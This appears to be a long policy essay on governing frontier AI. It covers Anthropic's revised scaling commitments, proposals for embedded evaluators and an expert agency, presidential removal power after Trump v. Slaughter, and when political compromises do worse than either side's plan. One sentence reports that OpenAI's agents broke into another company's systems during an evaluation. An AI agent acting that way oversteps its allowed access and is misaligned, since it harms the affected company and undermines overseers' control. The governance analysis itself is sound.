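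The evidence had also been less clear than Anthropic hoped. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Some of the protections Anthropic had planned for later models, such as security against the most capable foreign intelligence services, looked impossible for one company to provide alone.

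Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. If it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will hold back until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all competitors with similarly capable models have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is the case that makes people worry about racing. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by an Anthropic employee in a personal capacity, points out that the company always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. That is a fair answer to a charge of bad faith, but it also means the original pledge was weaker than many people had assumed.

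So voluntary restraint worked while it demanded fairly little of companies, and Anthropic withdrew its most demanding commitment before it had to act on it. In its revised policy, Anthropic recommends that third parties decide whether each frontier developer's safety case is adequate. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow down without regulation. By September 2026 Amodei had written that "we" need to "pace the frontier", and Altman had agreed.

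David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, told the two companies to go ahead and slow down. In a post on X quoted in Townhall (2026), he argued that they have a duopoly at the frontier and, by their own account, a growing lead, so they can stop without anyone's permission if their unreleased models frighten them. He suspected them of wanting a cartel and an approval process in which evaluators close to Anthropic would police smaller competitors. He wrote that demanding regulation as a condition of slowing down would look like blackmail.

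Sacks is right that a company afraid of its next model can decline to build it, and a growing lead over everyone else would make that easier. His suspicion also has some merit, since Kahn's experience with the airlines suggests that established firms can benefit from being regulated. But by Sacks's own account neither company is far ahead of the other, so each would need to trust the other to stop. He tells them to agree not to build superintelligence and, in the same post, dismisses the idea that they need relief from antitrust law. Yet antitrust lawyers worry about precisely this kind of agreement, in which two dominant competitors hold back a product.

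He expects lawsuits and customers to do much to keep AI companies careful. A company whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack could face huge claims, and he thinks customers want more predictable models after the Hugging Face episode, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation. This pressure should work for harm that a court can trace and a company can pay for. It would do much less to prevent a pandemic, which could cause damage far greater than any company is worth.

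Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, conclude instead from the limits of corporate restraint that the law should be strengthened. They wrote in March, just after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI had made its own deal with the administration within hours of Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's models. Altman promised to uphold the same principles as Anthropic, but Sanders and Schneier couldn't see how he would. They argue that because the leading models perform about equally well, a reputation for ethics helps a company stand out, and that Anthropic's stand was mostly posturing that may have been worth the lost contracts. They don't object to a company choosing its customers or to the Pentagon choosing its suppliers. But they argue that if the public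 finds AI mass surveillance unacceptable, it should pass a law against the military doing it and strengthen the legal protections around procurement so that officials can't force a company to give way.

The dispute is a problem for the argument that dispersed power limits the government because each developer can refuse it. If the developers' products are interchangeable, the government needs only one of them to agree. The competition that made Anthropic's pause pledge hard to keep also makes a refusal easy to get around. A statute would bind every supplier and the Pentagon, but Congress would have to pass it, and in February Anthropic complained that AI safety had yet to gain real traction at the federal level.

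## The case for independent expert control

Congress could also take some of these decisions away from both the firms and the president. Elected politicians would decide what they want from AI and how much risk the public should bear, and specialists would decide whether a system meets that standard. For example, Congress might rule out any model that gives a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. A technical agency would then design the tests, run them on each new model and publish the results. Its members would serve fixed terms and own no shares in AI companies, so they would have no reason to pass a failed model to keep their jobs after an election or to profit from its launch.

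The closest precedent for this division of labour is the independent central bank.

### Why governments delegated interest rates

A government that controls interest rates has trouble keeping its promises about inflation. Suppose it promises to hold inflation at 2%, and unions and employers agree pay rises on that basis. If the government then cuts interest rates before an election, firms hire more people, and most of the price rises arrive after the vote. Unions and employers learn to expect this and build higher inflation into the next pay deal, so the country ends up with higher inflation and no lasting gain in jobs. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the general problem in 1977. A government can be sincere when it makes a promise and still have good reason to break it later, and people who foresee this won't believe the promise.

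Delegation helps because central bankers don't stand for election. Their task is also narrow. In Britain, the finance minister sets the inflation target and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate it expects will meet it. Parliament could take that power back, but it would have to do so in public.

Officials may sincerely promise to block unsafe models, but be tempted to give way when a developer's most valuable model narrowly fails a test just as a foreign rival catches up. A developer that expects the government to give way has less reason to pay for safeguards. Companies can abandon such promises too, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge.

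The best-known evidence for central bank independence is a 1993 paper by Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers. They compared 16 developed countries from 1955 to 1988 and measured each central bank's independence by averaging two existing indices, based on factors such as who appointed the bank's leaders and whether the bank had to finance the government. Countries with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation. Independence had no clear relationship with economic growth or unemployment, so countries seemed to achieve low inflation without sacrificing either growth or jobs.

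Other economists soon disputed whether independence had caused the low inflation. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that where the financial industry strongly opposed inflation, it secured both low inflation and an independent central bank. In 1997 Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found that independence explained little of the difference in inflation between countries once they accounted for other causes, such as openness to trade. A correlation across 16 countries can't show whether independence lowers inflation. The argument about promises may still be sound. But Posen's objection matters for AI because it suggests that a law protecting experts works only while some powerful group wants them protected.

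### What AI lacks by comparison

Central bankers have a simple inflation target and a monthly price index that shows how close they are to it. An agency regulating AI would have no comparable target or measure. It would have to weigh the risks of biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI against each other and against the benefits people lose when it delays a model, and people don't agree on how to make these trade-offs.

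AI developers don't agree on when to test their models. As Hastings-Woodhouse reported in 2025, OpenAI's safety framework required new tests each time a model's effective computing power (which also counts improvements in algorithms) doubled. Anthropic required them at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. xAI was the only one to name the tests it would use to track dangerous capabilities, but it hadn't decided which scores would trigger a response.

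An AI regulator also learns less from experience than a central bank does. A central bank that sets interest rates too low will see inflation rise, and can usually correct the mistake. An agency that approves dangerous models may look successful for years until one of them causes a disaster. If the agency is too strict, that is hard to prove, because nobody sees whether the models it blocked would have been harmless.

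Drug regulation, in which a company must run trials before the government licenses its product, is another possible precedent. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, warn that applying this approach simplistically would suit frontier AI badly. Unlike a pill, an AI model can change after approval, because its developer can give it new tools and customers can connect it to systems that no tester saw. Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security company XBOW and has tested unreleased models from the main developers, describes the difficulty in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese report based on CNBC's coverage. Outside testing can show that a model is able to do something dangerous. To judge whether the whole system is dangerous, testers may also need its instructions, permissions, security controls and activity logs, and even then a serious fault may appear only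 in conditions they never tried.

These gaps are a reason not to give experts a general mandate to make AI "safe". They matter much less for narrower tasks that experts can already do fairly well, such as checking whether a known jailbreak still works or whether a hired team of hackers can steal a model's weights.

### What experts could decide or block

The weakest form of independent expert control already exists. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside frontier developers, and he committed Anthropic to accepting them. They would have about as much access as the company's own risk staff and could publish their findings with limited redactions. By November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, who can't stop it from training or releasing anything. Ziegler, an evaluator, says evaluators like him have no veto either, but they can make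 sure a company knows about a risk before it decides.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September, also calls for external auditors. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* points out that the accord doesn't mention government oversight. An auditor who finds a problem has to rely on the company to fix it.

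On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation that would go much further. It has five principles, which the conservative site Hot Air sets out in some detail while attacking them:

- Developers would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before release. They would disclose serious incidents publicly.
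- Government agencies, or private organisations that the government licenses, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block training, internal use or release if it found an unacceptable risk, subject to a defined administrative process.
- Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators, who could be government employees or work for licensed private organisations.
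- A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait.
- A qualified agency would set capability thresholds and the safety requirements that go with them, and would block models that passed a threshold without meeting the requirements, even if they posed no imminent danger.

The waiting period is meant to keep people involved when AI systems build their successors. Anthropic plans to try a shorter, 14-day version, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report. The company also postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. These steps show that a leading firm can accept some delay, but they don't test the proposal's main feature,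 an outsider's power to impose a delay the firm doesn't want.

Hastings-Woodhouse would put the experts inside the state. She suggests seven safety features for a centralised project, and the expert board with power to approve or refuse new training runs is only one of them. The others are:

- rules for reporting dangers quickly to the project's leaders, with protection for dissenters and whistleblowers;
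- pause protocols, which both technical staff and leaders could trigger;
- internal auditors, and a risk-monitoring team separate from the people managing the risks;
- a division to follow rival countries' progress and prepare for crises;
- research on ways to verify an international agreement limiting AI;
- limits on how much authority the project gives to AI systems that do its research.

The board can act only on what it knows, so technical staff would have to report at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a listed capability. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, an American intelligence system that in its first year cut the time urgent warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The pause protocols would require developers to show at each checkpoint that it was safe to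 continue.

### Do experts have the authority?

Nobody votes for a technical board, and its decisions could cost companies billions or expose the public to serious danger. Chief Justice John Roberts made a constitutional version of this objection in a 2026 case about federal regulators, writing that officials must be removable to stay "accountable to the President, and the President to the people" (quoted in Texas Public Radio, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026).

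Supporters of delegation can reply that the board's authority comes from an elected legislature, which sets the board's task and can change or abolish the board. Delegation is also practical, because a legislature that had to vote on every new test would always be behind AI development. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who takes a whole day to greet another tree.

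The reply works only if the legislature chooses the goal, but Amodei's outline leaves much of that choice to the agency. Setting a capability threshold means deciding how much danger to accept. Central banking offers some precedent for this, since Congress gave the Federal Reserve a broad mandate for stable prices and the Fed chose the 2% inflation target. But people disagree far more about AI. The Los Angeles Times quotes Altman's view that the world "should accept some bad things happening" for the technology's benefits. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control, while Amodei considers even a pause undesirable, and no safety test can settle that disagreement.

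Even defining a frontier model involves a political choice. Hot Air includes a complaint that draft legislation from Anthropic would cover models trained with 10^25 operations, about a hundredth of what the largest models now use. Experts can estimate how dangerous those smaller models are, but Congress should decide whether their developers must bear the cost of regulation. A good law would at least state which harms count, how much risk of them is acceptable, and what the agency must do when the evidence is unclear.

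### Do experts depend on the firms?

The people who best understand frontier models mostly work for the developers, used to work for them or need their permission to see the models. Julie Andersen Hill, a specialist in banking law at the University of Wyoming, told CNBC that if AI companies choose their evaluators, control what the evaluators see and can ignore their conclusions, the arrangement looks much like an internal compliance department. Critics also accuse Anthropic of recommending evaluators with whom it has conflicts of interest. Hot Air claims that the auditors are only nominally independent of Anthropic because they share its funders and social circle. This hostile account relies heavily on association, but shared funding is a real problem even if every evaluator is honest.

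Government bodies can depend on the industry too. OpenAI wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of a federal standards agency, to be the main American overseer of AI. The Los Angeles Times doubts the centre could be independent, because nearly every AI company belongs to that agency's AI standards consortium.

According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic has proposed that each developer hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop developers from seeking out lenient ones. Assigning evaluators matters more than rating them, because an evaluator with no current ties to a developer may still hope for a future contract. Evaluators would also need a legal right to see the models, because a company could otherwise punish a critical report by restricting access.

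Bank supervision, which Amodei gives as a precedent, shows the uses and limits of stronger powers. Hill notes that American bank examiners can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth, replace its managers or, in extreme cases, close it. Supervisors have still failed to prevent major bank collapses, and critics have often accused them of being too close to the banks. Constant supervision is also expensive, which favours large firms. Sacks predicts that models would queue for approval at a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026)).

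Given these weaknesses, experts shouldn't be the only check. Under Amodei's proposal, a company that met every safety requirement could still face a lawsuit if its model caused harm. That would give the company a reason to look for dangers its evaluators had missed.

### Can politicians remove them?

Fixed terms protect experts only if a president can't dismiss them early. For 91 years, the U.S. Congress could give members of some agencies that protection. The Supreme Court ended that protection for most of them in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, because her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The statute let him remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The justices held, six to three, that this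 limit was unconstitutional because the commission exercises executive power and the president must control those who exercise it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says that executive power includes issuing binding rules for private parties, deciding cases against them within an agency and suing them on the government's behalf. An agency that ordered a company not to release a model would almost certainly be exercising executive power, so a president who wanted the model released could dismiss the agency's members. The president could probably also dismiss members of the board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposed nine months before the ruling, since that board would direct a project run by the executive branch.

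The central bank remains an exception, but an AI agency would struggle to qualify for it. In *Slaughter*, the justices said that the Federal Reserve may be different because it follows a distinct tradition going back to the first national banks. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, they ruled five to four that Lisa Cook could stay on the Fed's board while her case continued. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reads that decision as holding the Fed's protection constitutional. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says that the Court didn't consider the question because the government had conceded it. On either reading, an AI regulator founded in 2027 would have no comparable history to rely on.

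Congress may have more freedom to protect officials from dismissal if they work for a body that only investigates and reports. The justices noted that not every office Congress creates carries executive power, and contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". They didn't promise that Congress could protect such officials. Even if it can, it probably couldn't give federal experts both secure jobs and the power to block a model.

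Voting and attendance rules can indirectly protect a body that has the power to block decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority, for the body to act. Suppose an AI commission has three members from the president's party and two from the other, and needs four votes for any decision. The president's party can't act alone, and if the president dismisses the other two members, the commission can't act at all.

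The effect depends on how Congress writes the law. If developers need the commission's approval to release a model, a commission that cannot act stops every release, which gives the president a strong reason to fill the empty seats. If developers may release a model unless the commission objects, dismissing two members lets every release go ahead. Amodei's outline gives the government a power to block, which seems closer to the second rule, though a bill could require approval instead. Requiring approval would protect the experts better, but a dispute over appointments could then delay harmless models for months.

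Private evaluators would help only partly. A president couldn't dismiss a private organisation's staff, but he could dismiss the heads of the agency that licensed it. State regulators would be safer, because they don't work for him. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and let states adopt stricter rules, which would let a state keep its own expert body even if a president took control of the federal one.

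Any federal version also has to become law. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats would take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and might pass AI legislation, even though the White House would probably be unenthusiastic. If Trump vetoed a bill that limited his influence over AI, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him.

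## When a compromise is worse than either side's plan

Any form of government control over advanced AI in the United States would probably require a law, and passing one would require a compromise. A president who wants a national project, legislators who want outside oversight and companies that want to keep their freedom would each have to accept something they dislike. On one view, this compromise is the main danger. Someone who holds this view might accept either a well-supervised government project or several competing private developers, but still fear a plan that combines the two.

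A worst-of-both-worlds compromise does worse than either side's complete plan at something both sides want, such as preventing a catastrophic accident or stopping one person from using AI to seize power. Almost every compromise disappoints somebody, so disappointment alone doesn't qualify. If the security camp gets less secrecy than it asked for, for example, the country may be no worse off.

Defenders of compromise usually apply a lower standard. In *Valuing Compromise for the Common Good*, the political theorists Gutmann and Thompson (2013) mainly ask whether a deal improves on the status quo. A deal can pass that test and still be worse than both complete plans. Such a deal may be worth accepting if neither plan has the votes, but if either plan could have passed, the negotiators have given up a better outcome.

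### Measures that only work together

Two measures are complementary if each works well only alongside the other. Centralisation and outside oversight may be an example. A single project has no rivals to expose its mistakes, so it badly needs outside inspectors. Competing developers can expose one another's mistakes, and heavy inspection might cost so much that only the largest survive.

A simple function shows what can go wrong. Let x be the degree of centralisation, from 0 (many rival developers) to 1 (a single project), and let y be the amount of outside oversight, also from 0 to 1. Let the value of an arrangement be:

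V = xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)

The first term is high when both measures are high, and the second when both are low.

| Arrangement | x | y | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supervised project | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Many lightly supervised rivals | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Halfway on both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One unsupervised project | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Many heavily supervised rivals | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A compromise can lose much of the value of both sides' plans. For example, the government might merge half the industry into one project and send in inspectors who can examine the models but can't stop a release. Too few rivals would remain to catch the merged project's mistakes, and the inspectors would have too little power to make up for it.

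Trading inspections for a single project is worse than either side's plan. Suppose the state's supporters care most about getting a single project, and the firms' supporters care most about keeping inspectors out. The state's supporters give up inspections, the firms' supporters accept a single project, and both can tell their voters that they won. This leaves a single project that no outsider supervises.

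Politicians trade like this all the time, often with good results. Brookings' *The Depressing Logic of Reform's Bad Prospects* gives the usual account of congressional committees, in which members control policy within their own committees in return for leaving the others alone, and everyone gains. Such trades work when the value of one item doesn't depend on the other. A farm subsidy, for example, is worth about the same to farmers whether or not another state gets a bridge.

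Negotiators who understand the scores may still agree to a zero because they disagree about how the measures interact, or because they answer to groups that follow only one of them. The most likely reason is probably a promise to add the missing half later. Congress could authorise the project at once because the foreign threat seemed urgent, and leave oversight for next year's bill. By then the project's leaders would control the most capable systems, few outsiders would know what to ask about, and the people who wanted inspectors would have nothing left to offer in exchange.

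Gradual reform can also get stuck. A small increase in centralisation (x) changes the value (V) by 2y − 1 times that increase, where y is oversight, so more centralisation helps only where oversight is above half. At the midpoint, changing either measure alone leaves the value at 0.5. Raising both to 0.8 lifts it to 0.68, while raising centralisation to 0.8 and cutting oversight to 0.2 lowers it to 0.32. A government that tried one change at a time from the midpoint would see no improvement and might conclude that reform was pointless.

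Economists call the general version of this problem the problem of second best. *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025) links the theory to a 1956 article by Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster. An essay from the free-market F. A. Hayek Program explains that when a market violates two or more of the conditions for an ideal market, fixing one violation doesn't guarantee an improvement, and adding another might even help. Many economists had assumed that meeting one more condition was always an improvement. A monopoly that pollutes is a standard example. It restricts its output to keep prices high, so it pollutes less than competing firms would. If the government breaks it up without passing a law against pollution, prices fall and the air gets dirtier.

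The theory of second best doesn't specify how often partial reform backfires, and economists disagree about what to do in the meantime. Ng argued that when a government can reach neither the ideal nor the best available substitute, meeting the ideal conditions one by one is the best policy in quite general circumstances. *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (Lipsey 2012) rejects this. *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* (Lipsey 2007) had already criticised general rules for piecemeal improvement, because the models behind them often make false assumptions and include only a few of the ways real markets fall short of the ideal. The Hayek Program essay is harsher and compares the theory to filling imaginary boxes. Anyone who claims that a particular AI deal is harmful therefore has to show how its parts interact, and can't cite second best as proof.

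The function above can't prove it either, because it is only an illustration. It was defined to give mismatched arrangements a zero, and nobody has measured AI policy on such a scale. The last row of the table is the most doubtful. Forethought thinks that several competing projects could work well under well-aimed regulation, which is closer to that row than to any other. If Forethought is right, oversight is worth having no matter how many developers there are, and the main mistake would be to trade it away.

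American health reform is a real example of measures that depend on each other. Gutmann and Thompson (2010) say that legislators can often build trust by settling the less contentious parts of an issue first, but that this was of limited use for the 2010 health law because its parts were too closely connected. Almost everyone wanted to contain costs, but many people opposed any requirement to buy insurance. If healthy people can wait until they fall ill to buy insurance, the remaining customers are sicker on average and premiums rise. A bill containing only the popular parts could therefore have made insurance more expensive.

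### Decisions that contradict their own reasons

Camps that can't agree on who should decide may settle for a board with members from each. Suppose a board of three officials must hold back a new model if it is dangerous and its safeguards are inadequate, and release it otherwise. The officials judge the model as follows.

| Official | Is the model dangerous? | Are its safeguards inadequate? | Vote |
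|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Hold |
| B | Yes | No | Release |
| C | No | Yes | Release |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Release |

Each official has reasoned correctly from their own beliefs, and nobody has traded a vote. But the board as a whole would have to announce that the model is dangerous, that its safeguards are inadequate, and that it can be released to the public.

Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) explains that a court should find a defendant liable for breach of contract only if a valid contract existed and the defendant broke it. If three judges split in the same pattern as the officials, they clear the defendant when they vote directly on liability but find him liable when they vote separately on the two questions.

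List and Pettit proved that the problem is not limited to majority voting. When the answer to one question depends on the answers to others, no method of combining members' views can work for every combination of rational views, count every member equally, treat every question in the same way, and always produce group answers that are complete, consistent and deductively closed. Complete means that the group takes a position on every question, consistent means that it never accepts both a claim and its opposite, and deductively closed means that it accepts whatever follows from the claims it has accepted.

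A board therefore has to give something up. It could vote only on the underlying questions and derive its decision from the results, which would hold the model in this example. But someone has to choose those questions, and the choice can have odd effects. Suppose the rule had a third condition, that the country can tolerate the delay. If each official rejected a different condition, all three would vote for release, yet every condition would have a two-to-one majority. Voting on the conditions would then hold a model that nobody on the board wanted to hold. List and Pettit describe a similar case in which three workers all oppose giving up a pay rise for a safety device, although separate majorities agree that the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss is bearable.

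The voting method also affects which mistakes the board makes. Suppose each official judges each question correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others. If the model is dangerous and its safeguards are inadequate, the original board of three holds it about 61% of the time by voting on the two questions separately, but only about 49% of the time by voting on the release. If the model is dangerous but its safeguards are adequate, the board wrongly holds it about 17% of the time by the first method and 11% by the second. Voting on the questions separately therefore prevents more dangerous releases but causes more needless delays. Elected politicians should probably decide in advance how to make that tradeoff.

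The law could instead let the chair decide whenever the votes conflict, but then control of the board depends on who appoints the chair. It could also require more than two thirds of the members to support any finding. With three linked questions, this prevents contradictions, but on a board of three it means everyone must agree. A, B and C don't all agree on any question, so what happens to the model would depend on the law's rule for deadlocks.

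Contradictions also disappear if an odd number of members can line up so that, on every question, all the yes votes are at one end, because the member in the middle then always sides with the majority. Board members who differed only in their general caution might line up like that, but a biologist, a computer security specialist and a diplomat probably wouldn't, because each would notice different problems.

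If the majority is right on both questions, the board has made a contradictory decision that releases a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. The release might still be right, since B or C may have understood the model better than their colleagues. But even when the decision is harmless, the developer can't tell what to fix, and a reviewing court has no coherent reason to examine, though any one of the three officials, deciding alone, could have given one.

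A legislature can produce the same kind of inconsistency through separate votes over several months. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes, in June to spend more on defence, and in September on whether to cut anything else. Congress might similarly vote in spring to require testing before every AI release, in summer to forbid delays longer than 30 days, and in autumn to refuse money for more testers. Each vote could win a majority and be a fair concession to one camp. But the testing agency would then have to rush its tests and approve models it had barely examined. Either side's plan would be better, since proper tests would catch some of the dangers and having no tests would at least not mislead the public into thinking someone had checked.

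### Agencies that their opponents help to design

In a 1989 chapter on the design of American agencies, the political scientist Terry Moe argued that the political compromises behind them cause much of their ineffectiveness. Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of student notes with many quotations from the chapter, gives his main claim as "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective."

Interest groups that want an agency rarely win outright, so they have to let its opponents help write the rules. Moe wrote that the opponents "want structures that work against effective performance." They ask for rights to present evidence, appeal and delay. They also want politicians to have influence over the agency's staff, and they want the agency to justify its decisions with objective assessments of the consequences. Any of these requests can sound fair, and some are, but an agency that has to satisfy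 all of them before it acts may rarely act.

The winners make things worse because they expect to lose power eventually. To protect the agency from a hostile future government, they write rigid instructions into the statute and limit political oversight, which they wouldn't do if they cared only about how well the agency worked. Presidents then add their own controls to make the agency follow their priorities.

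According to Moe, organised labour burdened the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the workplace safety regulator, with awkward provisions meant to force it to act, and business used its share of the compromise to divide responsibility among several bodies. He also wrote that the Environmental Protection Agency's arrangements matched nobody's idea of an effective bureaucracy.

Compromise could weaken an AI agency in the same way. Developers' allies in Congress might accept an agency only if it must prove that the benefits of delaying each model's release exceed the costs, developers can appeal before a delay takes effect, and Congress renews its budget every year. The agency's supporters, fearing what the next president might do, might write today's safety tests and computing thresholds into the statute. A few years later, the agency would be defending outdated tests in court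 while developers were already selling the models it wanted to examine.

Suppose the agency's approval also protected developers from lawsuits, a protection the industry might ask for in return for accepting regulation. The supporters' full plan had an effective regulator, and the developers' full plan let courts make them pay for harm. Under the compromise, the regulator would be too weak to prevent harm, and the courts could no longer make developers pay for it.

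Political conditions in Washington make such bargains likely. The American Interest's *The Decay of American Political Institutions* (2013) calls the American system a "vetocracy", in which polarised parties and constitutional checks let too many people block decisions. Anyone who can block a bill can demand a clause in it. The political scientist Schlozman goes further in *If It Doesn’t Work, Maybe Someone Wants It That Way*, blaming most failures of American government on groups that had a stake in preventing success. That seems too sweeping, because programmes also fail when officials lack money or don't know how to solve the problem.

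Moe's evidence is fairly thin for such a broad conclusion. He relied on three agencies, the two above and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, all from one wave of social regulation. His argument also makes it harder to blame compromise. If winners design clumsy agencies even when they get their way, then a side's complete plan rarely becomes law intact. A compromise might look worse than the agency that AI safety campaigners describe, but better than the one they would write into law while worrying about the next election.

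Some of the clumsiness may also be justified. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* describes protective structures as a way for policies to survive after the policymakers behind them lose power, though it faults earlier work for overlooking how much policymakers' calculations vary. Agencies can lose their separate identity, as the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency did in 1999 when the State Department took over its functions (*Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, 2019). An AI agency with slow procedures and a secure place in government might do more good over 20 years than an efficient one that the next president closes.

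### When the middle is the safest place

Compromise can also produce better policy than either side would alone, particularly when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose the right level of caution about AI is either 0 or 1, and each is equally likely. A government has to choose a level, a, before it finds out which is right, and its loss is the square of its error. The expected loss is:

½a² + ½(1 − a)²

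If the government chooses either extreme, it has an even chance of losing 0 or 1, so its expected loss is 0.5. If it compromises at the midpoint, it's certain to be wrong by 0.5 and lose 0.25, which is half the expected loss of either extreme.

When centralisation and oversight rise together, the earlier function becomes x² + (1 − x)², which is twice the expected loss here. That function measures value in the first example, so the midpoint is the worst point on the line between the two plans, but here the same curve represents loss, so the midpoint is best. Going halfway does harm when two policies have to match each other, and it helps when one policy has to match a fact that nobody knows yet.

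The result depends on large errors being much worse than small ones. If the loss equaled the size of the error, the midpoint and both extremes would have the same expected loss of 0.5. If anything short of the right answer failed completely, with a loss of 1, the midpoint would be certain to fail, while each extreme would have an even chance of success. Testing time might work this way. If evaluators need 90 days to find a particular fault, 45 days of testing would delay the developer half as long without finding the fault.

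A bargain can also miss the best hedge because it depends on each side's strength rather than on the evidence. Suppose full caution is 80% likely to be right. The level of caution that minimises the expected loss is then 0.8, where the loss is 0.16. Full caution has an expected loss of 0.2 and the midpoint 0.25, so splitting the difference does worse than adopting the cautious side's plan. A careful agency could find the right hedge without bargaining, but negotiation helps when each camp is overconfident or knows something the other doesn't. For example, developers may know how quickly they can repair a fault, while intelligence officials know who would exploit it.

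### Why governments make deals anyway

However good a plan is, it protects nobody unless it passes, and even sceptics admit that democracies depend on compromise. Kirshner's *Compromise and Representative Government* (2018) describes compromise as the "duct tape" that holds representative governments together. Rauch's *Political Realism* (2015) argues that government fails if leaders can't make deals "and make them stick."

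Gutmann and Thompson add that the status quo includes whatever follows from doing nothing. When politicians refuse a deal, markets, expiring agreements and other outside forces determine what happens. In AI, that probably means developers continue to build more capable systems while the camps wait for a better offer. Gutmann and Thompson also argue that rejecting a deal can make a future one harder to reach, because each side then trusts the other less. This is their reply to opponents of a deal, who often say they could get a better one later.

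Gutmann and Thompson also defend the incoherence that compromises tend to produce. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 cut the top rate of income tax from 50% to 28%, which went against many Democrats' principles, and removed $30 billion a year in deductions, which many Republicans had wanted to keep. No single theory of fair taxation could justify the whole package. Gutmann and Thompson see such incoherence as a sign of success because it can show that opposing values were respected in the process.

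This is a good answer to people who want every law to follow one set of principles, but it doesn't address the worry about complementary measures. The parts of the 1986 law rested on conflicting principles but worked well together in practice, since ending deductions helped to pay for the lower rates. A single AI project without inspectors could have the opposite fault, with concessions that each side finds principled but no working check on the people in charge.

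The 1986 law also suggests that a larger bargain can be safer than a small one. Alan Simpson and Erskine Bowles, who led a commission on the federal budget, found that as their proposal became tougher and more comprehensive, more members joined because they could see others making sacrifices too. Gutmann and Thompson use this to argue against looking only for points everyone already agrees on. For AI, a package with both a national project and strong inspectors might be easier to pass than its size suggests, and much safer than either one alone.

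Compromise can also make a law more legitimate. Gutmann and Thompson argue that democracy needs mutual respect between opponents, and that citizens have a right to take part in making laws even when they disagree deeply. Someone who thinks a national AI project is a mistake has more reason to accept it if their representatives helped shape it and won real protections. This argument applies well to questions of value, such as how much risk the public should bear for the sake of new medicines. It doesn't apply to whether a safeguard stops a known attack, because consulting both parties doesn't make the safeguard more effective.

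A compromise can also last longer, because fewer politicians want to repeal a law when power changes hands if both parties have a stake in it. President Biden issued his order on AI without Congress, and his successor revoked it little more than a year later. Gutmann and Thompson's examples are mixed, though. President George H. W. Bush agreed to raise several taxes just four years after the bipartisan tax reform, while the health law that Democrats passed without Republican support survived repeated attempts at repeal. But the health law was still a compromise among Democrats, and it soon had millions of beneficiaries who would fight to keep it. An AI law that mostly prevents rare disasters would have no obvious group like that to defend it, so it may need support from both parties more than a health law does.

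### What to ask about a proposed deal

Engineering programmes and surveillance reforms are a better guide than a formula to how often political bargains go wrong, but the examples above suggest what to ask before agreeing to one.

- Would each part still help if the rest never arrived? If a single project is acceptable only with inspectors, the law should forbid it to start training until the inspectors are at work. A promise to appoint them later isn't enough.
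- Does half of the measure do half the good? Half the money for a research programme may pay for half the research. A data centre with guards on only half its doors is not half secure.
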